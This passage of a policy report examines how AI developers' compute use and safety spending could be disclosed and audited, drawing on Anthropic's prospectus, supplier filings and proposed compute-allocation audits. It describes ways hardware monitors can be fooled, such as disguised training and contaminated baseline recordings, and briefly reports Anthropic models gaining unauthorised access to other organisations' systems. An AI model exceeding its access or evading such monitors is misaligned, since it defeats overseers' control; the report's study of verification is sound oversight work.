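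Reporting figures in bands can mislead readers about the size of a change. If a law uses bands of 40 to 60 per cent and 60 to 80 per cent, a rise from 41 to 59 per cent does not show, while a rise from 59 to 61 per cent moves the company into a higher band. Companies would also have a reason to stay just below the next band, as European firms do with size thresholds. Narrower bands would show the size of changes more accurately but reveal more to competitors.

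The right delay depends on how quickly the information loses its value. A three-month delay did not stop Danish concrete firms from using each other's prices, but it might be enough to hide the start of a training run until the model is nearly ready for release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests first giving auditors and regulators details of how a company's internal models relate to its public ones, then publishing those details after a short delay. A long delay would undermine the use of public reports to support restraint, because if figures appeared a year late, a developer could race all that time before its rivals found out.

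Simultaneous release prevents a late filer from reading its rivals' reports before deciding how to describe its own work, and no company has to reveal its figures first. Once the reports are out, though, competitors can use them as freely as if each company had published separately, so simultaneous release does not help prevent the coordination that occurred in Denmark.

A confidential layer protects more than the other tools do. Charnock and colleagues recommend it for compute figures that a company cannot summarise safely or that might intensify a race. They warn that a visible shift of compute towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research. When figures are kept confidential, the public depends on the reviewer's competence and independence, and on the terms of the review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a February 2026 Anthropic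 report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. When METR reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models, it read the full version and described what the company had removed from the public version (METR, 2026).

In the November assessment, the company under review also decided what the public could read. A law could instead have a regulator decide this after hearing the company's objections, and could require a public list of the kinds of evidence withheld.

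Some purposes of disclosure do not require publishing exact figures. A developer that will hold back only if its rivals do needs to know promptly and reliably whether each rival has met a limit, such as keeping capabilities research below 20 per cent of its compute. An auditor who has seen the records can publish that answer and keep the percentage confidential. Rivals would then learn little about a company's strategy, but outsiders could not tell whether it had used 2 per cent or 19 per cent.

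## What an AI developer's accounts show and leave out

Anthropic could decide what METR published about its research, but securities law and accounting rules determined most of the financial information in its prospectus, or Form S-1. Anthropic was the first standalone developer of the most advanced AI models to publish a prospectus, so the filing shows how much outsiders can learn about such a company from ordinary accounts.

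Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. News organisations saw a copy in September. The company filed publicly on 26 October and amended the prospectus on 2 and 10 November. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). Trading began on Nasdaq the next day, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports an opening price of $111.50.

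### How much compute serves customers

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The income statement does not show compute as a single line, because the cost is spread over three others:

- cost of revenue, which covers running Anthropic's Claude models for paying customers
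- research and development, which includes training new models
- sales and marketing, which includes fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) used figures from the filing to estimate how much compute went to purposes other than serving customers.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion | Status |
|---|---|---|
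| Revenue | 16.29 | Filed |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 8.95 | Filed |
| Cost of revenue | 2.38 | Filed |
| Free access to Claude | At most 0.64 | Journalists' estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least 5.93 | Calculated with that estimate |

Cost of revenue was $2.38 billion and compute spending was $8.95 billion, so serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of compute spending. The share could be lower because cost of revenue can include things other than compute. If $0.3 billion of it paid for customer support staff, for example, the share would be 23 per cent.

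Some of the remaining compute ran Claude for people who pay nothing. Subtracting both amounts from the total (8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64) leaves $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for training, research and internal use. This is a minimum, because both subtracted amounts are upper limits. It does not depend heavily on the journalists' estimate for free access. If free access had cost nothing, the minimum would be 73 per cent.

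Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, which leaves at least 62 per cent for everything else. The ceiling for the first half of the year was 44 per cent. Gan also cites an outside estimate that about 60 per cent of the year's compute spending went to research and development. This is compatible with the 62 per cent figure, which also includes free users and internal use.

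The 27 per cent figure applies only to the first half of 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports compute spending of about $18.8 billion for the first nine months but does not give the cost of revenue for that period.

### What the shared pool hides

Tom's Hardware found no explanation in the filing of how Anthropic divides compute among training, research and serving customers. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". According to Gan, it also says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

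Anthropic must divide its compute costs between types of expense to prepare an income statement. But the accounting rules do not require it to separate a large training run from a small experiment, because both count as research and development. If it moved half of its research compute from experiments to training, its accounts could look the same.

Even the line between research costs and the cost of serving customers is debatable. OnlyCFO (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, points out that models released in the previous six months produced over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If models go out of date that quickly, developing the next one looks more like a running cost than a long-term investment. Anthropic keeps about 85 per cent of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. OnlyCFO calculates that this margin would fall to about 55.5 per cent if half of research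 and development spending counted as a cost of serving them. The choice of half is arbitrary, but the calculation shows how much the margin depends on how a company classifies the cost of building its models.

The filing also gives little information about how much compute Anthropic uses. Anthropic says it uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but Tom's Hardware found no percentages for each type and no figures for electrical capacity. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether higher spending bought more compute or the same compute at a higher price.

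Anthropic's compute spending rose from $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.86 billion in the third, an increase of 77 per cent. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $5 billion of this went on short-term capacity, which Anthropic described as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year agreements. If short-term capacity cost 50 per cent more per unit, and all the second quarter's compute came at the lower price, the $5 billion would have bought only as much as $3.33 billion at the lower price, and the quantity of compute would have grown by 47 per cent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because coverage of the filing does not give the actual difference in price.

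### Filling in the blanks

The October version of the prospectus left several important figures blank, including the total of Anthropic's future commitments for compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and estimated the total at $782 billion to $807 billion. Reuters had earlier reported at least $518 billion, based on the leaked draft.

The amendment of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion. This excluded a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under agreements without a fixed commitment, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion. The journalists' figures had mixed minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates, so they did not measure quite the same thing. They also could not include deals Anthropic had not described.

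The table of commitments had been blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing. The National Law Review also explains the timing of the third-quarter results. Under SEC rules, the June accounts would generally have become out of date on 13 November, so Anthropic needed to add the September figures for the registration to take effect on or after that date. An expiry date for old figures can therefore make a company publish new ones promptly if it wants something from the regulator, such as permission to sell shares.

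### Safety in words instead of figures

The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft prospectus did not disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research. Coverage of the public version and its amendments mentions no such figure either, and the National Law Review's account of what the first amendment added and still left blank does not refer to safety spending. Anthropic has published an estimate of safety's share of its research compute separately, in a blog post. Accounting rules allow the omission because they require only a total for research and development.

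The prospectus discusses safety at length in words, and its section on risks runs to more than 90 pages. According to a later article in The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve protection against theft. The company also suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

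Delaying a product for safety reasons could cost a company more than its whole safety research budget. If a month's delay reduced future sales by $1 billion, the company's accounts would not show that loss as an expense, because accounts don't record sales that were never made. A total for safety spending would also omit the loss unless its definition covered delays.

Investors are the main audience for a prospectus, which may affect how a company writes about safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic played down both the danger from AI and its willingness to accept real costs for safety. This is one reader's judgement, but a company selling shares has a reason not to suggest that it will sacrifice profits. A law that required companies to report a safety figure might give the same company a reason to exaggerate it.

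### OpenAI's tax returns and leaked accounts

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, so the public could read its early tax returns, filed on Form 990. The form's expense table can show spending on computing, but its columns don't separate work to make AI more capable from work to make it safer, because both belong in the programme column at a research charity.

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, which took over most of its work. A Form 990 generally covers one legal entity, so the charity's return stopped giving a detailed picture of the whole organisation's spending before that spending became very large.

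OpenAI is still private and has put off its own listing. The public knows about its audited 2025 accounts only through the press. According to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron obtained the figures and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute and one of its investors.

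OpenAI had already paid to have these accounts prepared and audited, which weakens any claim that publishing them would be a heavy burden. But a leak is a poor substitute for a filing, because readers cannot count on another leak next year and see only what a journalist chooses to report.

The two companies are also difficult to compare. Gan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. Anthropic's higher figure of 66 per cent does not show that it is more focused on research, because that figure includes internal use, covers a later period and is a minimum rather than a best estimate.

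### What suppliers and investors reveal

Facts about a private company can also appear in the filings of listed companies that do business with it. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Most came from investment funds that held a stake in the company, but some described its compute.

| Company | Connection with Anthropic | What its SEC filings disclosed |
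|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Rents it computing capacity | Its name and a price of $1.25 billion a month |
| TeraWulf | Leases it a data-centre campus in Kentucky | Its name, a 20-year term and a capacity of about 401 megawatts |
| Amazon | Supplier and investor | Its name and the value of the investment, but no amount for the compute deal |
| Google | Supplier and investor | The compute deal only as part of a total for all cloud customers |
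| Broadcom | Guarantees $29 billion of debt used to buy chips for it | "A customer" |
| CoreWeave | Supplier, in a deal reported at $6.8 billion | Nothing |

The largest deals were often the hardest to see. Securities law requires companies to disclose what is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor in that company. A contract worth $15 billion a year matters a great deal to SpaceX, but Google can report an even larger deal only as part of a total of hundreds of billions. Companies also have some discretion. Broadcom referred only to a customer in its filing about a chip financing, but named Anthropic in a press release about the same financing.

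SpaceX originally disclosed the contract without attaching it to its prospectus. In May 2026 SEC staff asked whether the company had considered filing it as a material contract. Such questions can bring out details that neither party would have volunteered.

Anthropic's prospectus later gave a much larger figure. *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to pay SpaceX's AI subsidiary up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available. Anthropic had signed or amended several agreements between May and October. Anyone relying on the SpaceX filing would have estimated annual payments of $15 billion, when the new full-capacity rate was about $37 billion.

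Despite these gaps, a supplier's filing is useful for checking a developer's report. Neither company can easily change the other's books, and a lease can include a physical quantity, such as TeraWulf's 401 megawatts. However, suppliers usually disclose the capacity a customer has rented, not what the customer does with it.

### AI inside large groups

Large technology groups can hide the cost of developing AI in their accounts by combining it with the costs of advertising, online shops and other businesses. A company that does little except develop AI cannot easily do this.

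Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities" in its annual report for 2024, together with some shared corporate costs. Meta's report for the same year divided the company into its apps, such as Facebook and Instagram, and its virtual-reality business, with no separate segment for AI. Readers could find each company's total spending on research and development and on buildings and equipment, but not how much of either went to training AI models.

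A technology group's accounts can show its investments in other AI developers more clearly than its own AI work. For the third quarter of 2025, Amazon reported a gain of $9.5 billion from its stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft said its net income was $3.1 billion lower because of OpenAI's losses, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Alphabet attributed part of a $10.7 billion gain to a private company that it did not name, but people familiar with the matter said it was Anthropic.

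If governments relied on company accounts to follow AI development, they would know most about the specialist developers that sell shares to the public and less about Google and Meta, even where those two were doing similar work on a similar scale.

### What accounts can and cannot settle

Accounts help investors judge whether a company can make a profit and pay its debts, and Anthropic's prospectus is informative on both. Its loss from running the business was $693 million in the first half of 2026, but its net loss was $80.7 billion, far more than its revenue of $16.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of the net loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares, so they became more valuable as Anthropic did.

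Readers can also compare the company's commitments with its available funds. Commitments of $70.7 billion fall due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the start of that year, according to figures in Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026).

Accounts are much less helpful to someone who wants to know how fast a company is making AI more capable, or how much effort it puts into safety. Gan's paper shows how much an outsider can infer. Gan considers whether extra compute for safety should be taken from customers or from capabilities research. In the paper's baseline model, it should come from capabilities research if that research uses more than 64 per cent of a developer's compute. Gan finds that at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers, which suggests that the compute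 should come from capabilities research.

Gan accepts that the 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent. Subtracting the estimate for free users lowers the minimum research share to 66 per cent. If internal use and safety research together took more than about 2 per cent of compute, or $0.2 billion in six months, the minimum for capabilities research would fall below 64 per cent. The accounts do not separate these uses, so they cannot show whether Anthropic was above or below that level.

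Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter, but publishing more often will not add the missing categories. The new American rule on breaking down expenses may not help much either, because payments for rented cloud computing fit none of the kinds of cost it lists. Much of Anthropic's largest expense may therefore end up in the remainder, which a company only has to describe in words.

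## Reporting and checking compute use

A disclosure regime could fill the gaps in AI developers' accounts by requiring them to report compute in physical units. It would need a common unit, rules on what to count, and ways to check both the total and how a developer divides it.

### Measuring one training run

The usual measure of a single training run is the number of FLOP it took:

computation = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

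The peak rate is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that rate the chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and averages 40 per cent of that rate during training. The run takes 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

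An auditor can check the number of chips and the dates against other records, but utilisation usually comes from the developer's own measurements. If the developer reported 30 per cent utilisation, the total would fall to 4.7 × 10²⁵. The peak rate also depends on the number format. Many chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the developer must state in its filing which format it used.

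A training total also omits the compute that a model uses when it answers questions. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, discusses "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. To match these models on certain tests, an ordinary model would need ten times as much training compute. A law that covers only training compute would therefore miss a growing part of what makes models capable.

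### Adding up different chips

GPU-hours are a simpler measure of a company's total use because nobody has to estimate utilisation. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so the run above took 20,000 × 90 × 24, or 43.2 million GPU-hours. However, a developer who raises utilisation from 30 to 45 per cent gets 50 per cent more computation from the same number of GPU-hours.

Most large developers use several types of chip, so they must convert the hours used on each type to equivalent hours on one type before adding them up. The table shows an invented company's use over two weeks, with the H100 as the common chip.

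| Chip | Hours used (million) | H100s that do the same work | H100 hours (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Newer chip | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Older chip | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | | 22 |

If the company uses the newer chips only for capabilities research and the others only to serve customers, capabilities research takes 10 ÷ 22, or 45 per cent, of its compute. If it counts each newer chip as 2 H100s instead of 2.5, the share falls to 8 ÷ 20, or 40 per cent. If it counts chips without converting them to H100s, the share is 21 per cent.

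*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that peak rates, the obvious basis for the ratios, are theoretical ceilings and become less comparable as chip designs diverge. A regulator could instead time each type of chip on a standard set of tasks. No single ratio will suit every use, since a chip that is good at training may be less good at running trained models for customers.

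Policymakers and analysts already measure compute in H100s. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than a small amount of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at about 760 H100s.

### What to count

Even with a fixed unit, developers can report different totals for the same work. Seven rules would close the main loopholes.

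| Rule | Loophole or bad incentive it removes |
|---|---|
| Count failed runs and experiments as well as the final run | A developer reports only the last, successful run |
| Count the compute that produces training data | A large model does much of the work by writing examples for a smaller one |
| Count every stage of training | A developer moves work to a stage that the rule leaves out |
| Count work that affiliates, contractors and cloud companies do for the developer | The work takes place on somebody else's chips |
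| Fix number formats and conversion ratios in advance | A developer chooses the ratios that give the most flattering result |
| Report safety testing separately, and exclude it from any total that triggers extra duties | A developer stays under a limit by testing less |
| Require records and a published method, and review the rules regularly | A developer changes its method quietly, or exploits a rule that technology has overtaken |

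The second rule is hard to apply to a single model. Suppose a large model generates training examples for ten smaller ones. If each smaller model's total includes all the compute that went into the large one, the same compute is counted ten times. A company-wide report avoids this because it counts each GPU-hour once.

The sixth rule protects safety testing but tempts organisations to label other work as testing. Reporting the excluded amount separately at least lets readers see how large it is.

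### From a log to a public report

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a verified compute allocation disclosure. An AI company would regularly publish a statement of how it divides its compute among uses, and an outside auditor would check it. Larsen and Dean describe four steps: logging, classification, publication and audit.

First, the company keeps a database of all the compute it uses. Every entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time, and details that depend on the kind of work.

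| Kind of work | Who ran it | What it involved | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents that it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | The model and the amount of text, with a transcript where the company may keep one | Whether the results feed into training |
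| Internal use of models | The internal access key | The same | Whether the results feed into training, and any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | The same | The work that it monitors |

The last column helps an auditor trace work that passes between categories. For example, if an employee asks an AI agent to improve a training method, the agent may start 50 experiments. Without the links in this column, the experiments might look unrelated to the request.

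In the second step, the company converts all GPU-hours to one type of chip. It then uses AI and human reviewers to separate capabilities research from other work. Larsen and Dean count work as capabilities research if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They acknowledge that they have no precise definition and many cases are hard to classify. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

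The result might look like the first column of figures below. The second column is Larsen and Dean's example of a company that has deliberately moved compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Ordinary split | After slowing capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
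| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row covers customer use that also helps improve models, because the company trains on the text or a paraphrase of it. Larsen and Dean add this to capabilities research, which brings the capabilities total to 66 per cent in the ordinary split and 20 per cent in the other.

The third step is to publish a report, perhaps every two weeks. The report would give the split, explain how the company and the auditor reached it, and list the chip conversion ratios. It would also estimate the error and describe any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

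The company would also draw, say, 30 projects from outside capabilities research at random, in proportion to their compute, and describe them in the report. A capabilities project disguised as other work would have about a 96 per cent chance of appearing among 30 draws if it used 10 per cent of that group's compute (1 − 0.9³⁰), but only a 26 per cent chance if it used 1 per cent. Readers would still depend on the company to describe the projects honestly.

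Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53 law, and moving to financial filings or a dedicated legal duty as soon as possible. They accept that executives might still lie, or that employees might deceive executives, but they expect a chief executive who is answerable for the report to make the company check its figures.

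In the fourth step, a third party audits the report. Lifland divides the audit into checking that the compute the auditor can see is split as reported and making sure that the company is using no other compute. Lifland would like the results to be public but considers verification more important than publication.

Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

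### Checking the total

An auditor cannot tell from a developer's log alone whether the log is complete, and so needs evidence from outside the company, starting with how many chips the developer controls. If suppliers' records show that a developer received 60,000 chips, those chips could supply about 20.2 million GPU-hours in two weeks (60,000 chips × 336 hours). The log should record each of those hours as used or idle. If it covers only 50,000 chips, the auditor must find out whether the rest are in storage, on their way to another site or running unlogged work.

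A developer doesn't own the chips it rents, so the auditor also needs cloud companies' invoices and usage records. Asking every major cloud company for records of its dealings with the developer and the developer's affiliates is safer than relying on invoices the developer hands over. The American rule on rented compute may help create such records. According to ChinaTalk, it treats a data centre that does not answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. Exporters can also avoid one of the licence requirements for shipments to certain countries if they report the shipments monthly and the buyer is headquartered in the United States. However, these records exist to enforce export controls, and an auditor would need legal access to them.

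Electricity use provides a third check. Suppose a developer reports that 50,000 chips ran for two weeks, a total of 16.8 million GPU-hours. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site should consume 23.5 million kilowatt-hours. A meter reading of 26 million leaves 2.5 million unexplained, enough for another 1.8 million GPU-hours, or 11 per cent of the reported total. But if each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, the unexplained amount shrinks to about 3 per cent.

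The auditor could re-run some of the logged work to measure how much power it needs. The researcher Kimpson reports that this greatly narrows the range of hidden compute that could fit a given power reading. Electricity data can reveal undeclared work only at known sites. Chip and cloud records are better suited to finding undeclared sites.

### Energy reports from European data centres

An auditor could also compare a developer's report with what data centres tell the government. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use to a central database. According to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, only a minority of data centres submitted figures in the first round, and some member states sent nothing. Some sites reported that their computing equipment used more electricity than the whole building,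 an impossible result that a simple consistency test at filing would have caught.

Shared buildings also caused problems. The company that runs the building often knows the building's total electricity and water use but not what the customers' servers are doing. These totals are useful for auditing an AI developer only if the developer is the sole tenant or has a separate meter.

The public cannot see most site-level figures. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* that companies can keep them private under a confidentiality clause that legislators added after industry lobbying. The published totals for 2025 are 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity, up 26 per cent on 2024, and more than 8 million cubic metres of water, up 52 per cent. Dnews' *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers*, a Greek article based on reporting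 by Politico, notes that these totals are based on incomplete data. Some of the increase may therefore come from more sites reporting.

Only 44 of the 186 Dutch data centres with a capacity of at least 500 kilowatts had public electricity figures in late 2025, and 47 had public water figures, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say*. The investigation that produced these numbers, Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), led to a complaint that the EU is violating the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information.

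*EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (European Commission, 2026) says that the Commission has proposed a common rating scheme for data centres and is consulting on minimum standards until 14 December 2026. TechRadar reports the criticism that efficiency labels are no substitute for the raw figures, since a very efficient site can still use a huge amount of electricity. A label would be of little use to a compute auditor for the same reason. But the raw figures don't need to be public for an auditor to use them, because a law could let auditors see the site-level reports in confidence. This would work only if data centres file the reports and someone checks their quality.

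### Checking the split

To check how a company divides its compute, an auditor can sample logged jobs in proportion to their GPU-hours, read the code and data, and classify each job independently. If the auditor rejects the company's label for 6 of 200 jobs, the best estimate is that the company has misclassified 3 per cent of its logged compute, though with sampling error the true figure could be between about 1 and 6 per cent.

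A job's description may be false even if it fits the job's label. The auditor can check the description by re-running part of the job from a saved copy of the model, with the same code and data, and comparing the results with the original run's. The re-run also indicates how many GPU-hours the whole job should take. If the company logged 100,000 GPU-hours for work that needs 70,000, the other 30,000 may have gone to something else, or the original run may have been inefficient.

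Cryptography can prove some facts without revealing a model's internal settings. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces a proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. This could confirm that compute logged as customer service ran the model named in the log. The process takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating the reply normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

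Proving every reply this way would be impractical, but proving a sample is feasible. If a different model had generated 1 per cent of replies, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, one H100 would take about 47 minutes to produce proofs for 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each, after a one-off preparation of 39 minutes. But each proof covers only the sampled reply and cannot rule out other work on the same chips. Anthropic also does not promise that the running code matches the mathematical description in every respect.

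### Kimpson's test of electrical current

A chip draws electric current in a different pattern when it trains an AI model than when it serves customers. An auditor can measure the current with a coil around the power cable, without having to trust the company's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 short samples from one Nvidia H200 chip, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity, including idling. A program that learned from labelled samples distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy on model families it had not encountered. One method of disguise reduced its detection rate to between 48 and 88 per cent, but a second test raised the rate to at least 98 per cent.

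In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried another approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. The auditor records the current while a company does its declared work, then raises an alarm whenever later readings look different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and standing idle, and the undeclared work was training, some of it disguised in five ways.

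The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second periods that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, Kimpson alternated training with declared work in episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The chip generated text for only 0.475 of those 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was generating text, but the test was so short that the true rate could still be as high as about 6 an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. A practical system would have to combine signals from many chips or follow up only a sample of alarms.

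The method also depends on an honest initial recording. If the recording leaves out a kind of declared work, the monitor may sound an alarm almost constantly, which at least alerts the auditor. A more dangerous failure can occur if a company secretly trains a model during the recording. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no extra false alarms. Kimpson therefore recommends that auditors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and test the monitor with training they know about. Testing with known training would not have exposed the 90 seconds of contamination, because the monitor still detected ordinary training.

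Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The most advanced models are far larger and run on thousands of chips. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, though a determined company's might, and Kimpson did not test the disguise that had most weakened earlier detectors. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless.

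Electric current readings can help an auditor confirm that a chip logged as serving customers was not training a model. They are much less useful for checking the purpose of research, because training a model to be more capable and training one for a safety experiment may produce the same readings. The auditor has to read the code and data to tell them apart.

### What an error of 6 per cent would mean

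A report can be wrong because the company failed to log some of its compute, used compute outside the company or put work in the wrong category. Larsen and Dean think their basic method would be too weak if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They believe additional auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even then. They summarise this estimate without saying what the 6 per cent is a share of, which greatly affects what the report can prove.

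Since the report divides up total compute, the 6 per cent error most naturally means 6 per cent of the total. That is more than the 4 per cent for other research in the ordinary split, so a company could do no such research, label capabilities research as other research, and remain within the error. If the 6 per cent refers to the 64 per cent for capabilities research, the error is 3.8 per cent of all compute, which is still nearly as large as the 4 per cent. The error is small, about 0.24 per cent of all compute, only if the 6 per cent refers to the 4 per cent itself.

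A report that understates the share of compute used for capabilities work by six percentage points could still reveal a big change. For example, a company that reports cutting that share from 66 to 20 per cent might really have cut it to 26 per cent. The same error is more serious when there is a legal limit. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay very rapid AI-driven progress by a year. A company that reported 15 per cent but used 21 would be doing 40 per cent more capabilities research than the cap allows.

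Regulators should therefore ask for the error in each category as well as in the total. They could require a more intensive check of small categories such as safety research, because a sample drawn from all jobs would include few from those categories. For example, a sample of 200 jobs drawn in proportion to compute would include only about 8 from a category that uses 4 per cent of the compute.

### Cost and readiness

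Re-running work is affordable if the sample is small. For the invented company that uses 22 million H100 hours in two weeks, re-running 0.1 per cent would take 22,000 H100 hours. At $3 an hour, that is $66,000 every two weeks, or about $1.7 million a year. The company would also have to keep code, data and saved models long enough for the auditor to use them, and give the auditor a secure place to work.

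Investigations that rely heavily on AI can cost more than others. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that one outside investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens. OpenAI paid for the credits used in METR's inquiry into a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An auditor that needs free computing from AI companies has much the same conflict of interest as one that a filer hires directly.

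Registering chips would make total compute use easier to check but would require wider powers. Under one proposed agreement between the United States and China, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Critics call this mass surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already regulates some medicines in a similar way. It also guesses, without giving a calculation, that the rules would add a few per cent to the price of chips. The comparison with medicines is more persuasive for large data centres than it would be for every owner of a single chip.

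The most advanced checks are not ready for routine use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that a set of measures, including re-running models' outputs, might take about a year to put in place. These proposals are mostly for treaties between governments that distrust each other. A national disclosure regime could begin with simpler checks, because a government can demand invoices, question employees under oath and prosecute companies for false statements. Chip records, electricity bills and a sample of computing jobs would provide a useful first audit while researchers test hardware signals on larger systems.

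War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that each additional way of verifying AI development may expose valuable secrets, while limits on what inspectors can see leave some doubt about compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also have been spies. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical finding. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

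## Reporting spending on safety

Without a definition of safety research, an auditor cannot check how much a developer spends on it. Defining it is difficult because much of the work that makes AI models less likely to cause harm also makes them more capable or easier to sell. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on training a model to invent fewer facts. The model becomes less likely to mislead a doctor, but it also becomes more accurate and attracts more customers. The developer could defend reporting all or none of the $10 million as safety spending.

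### Where to draw the line

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start from the other side of the line. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use to improve their models, so they define capabilities work and exempt some narrow kinds of safety research and product development. They set three aims for the definition:

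- A limit on capabilities work should substantially slow AI progress.
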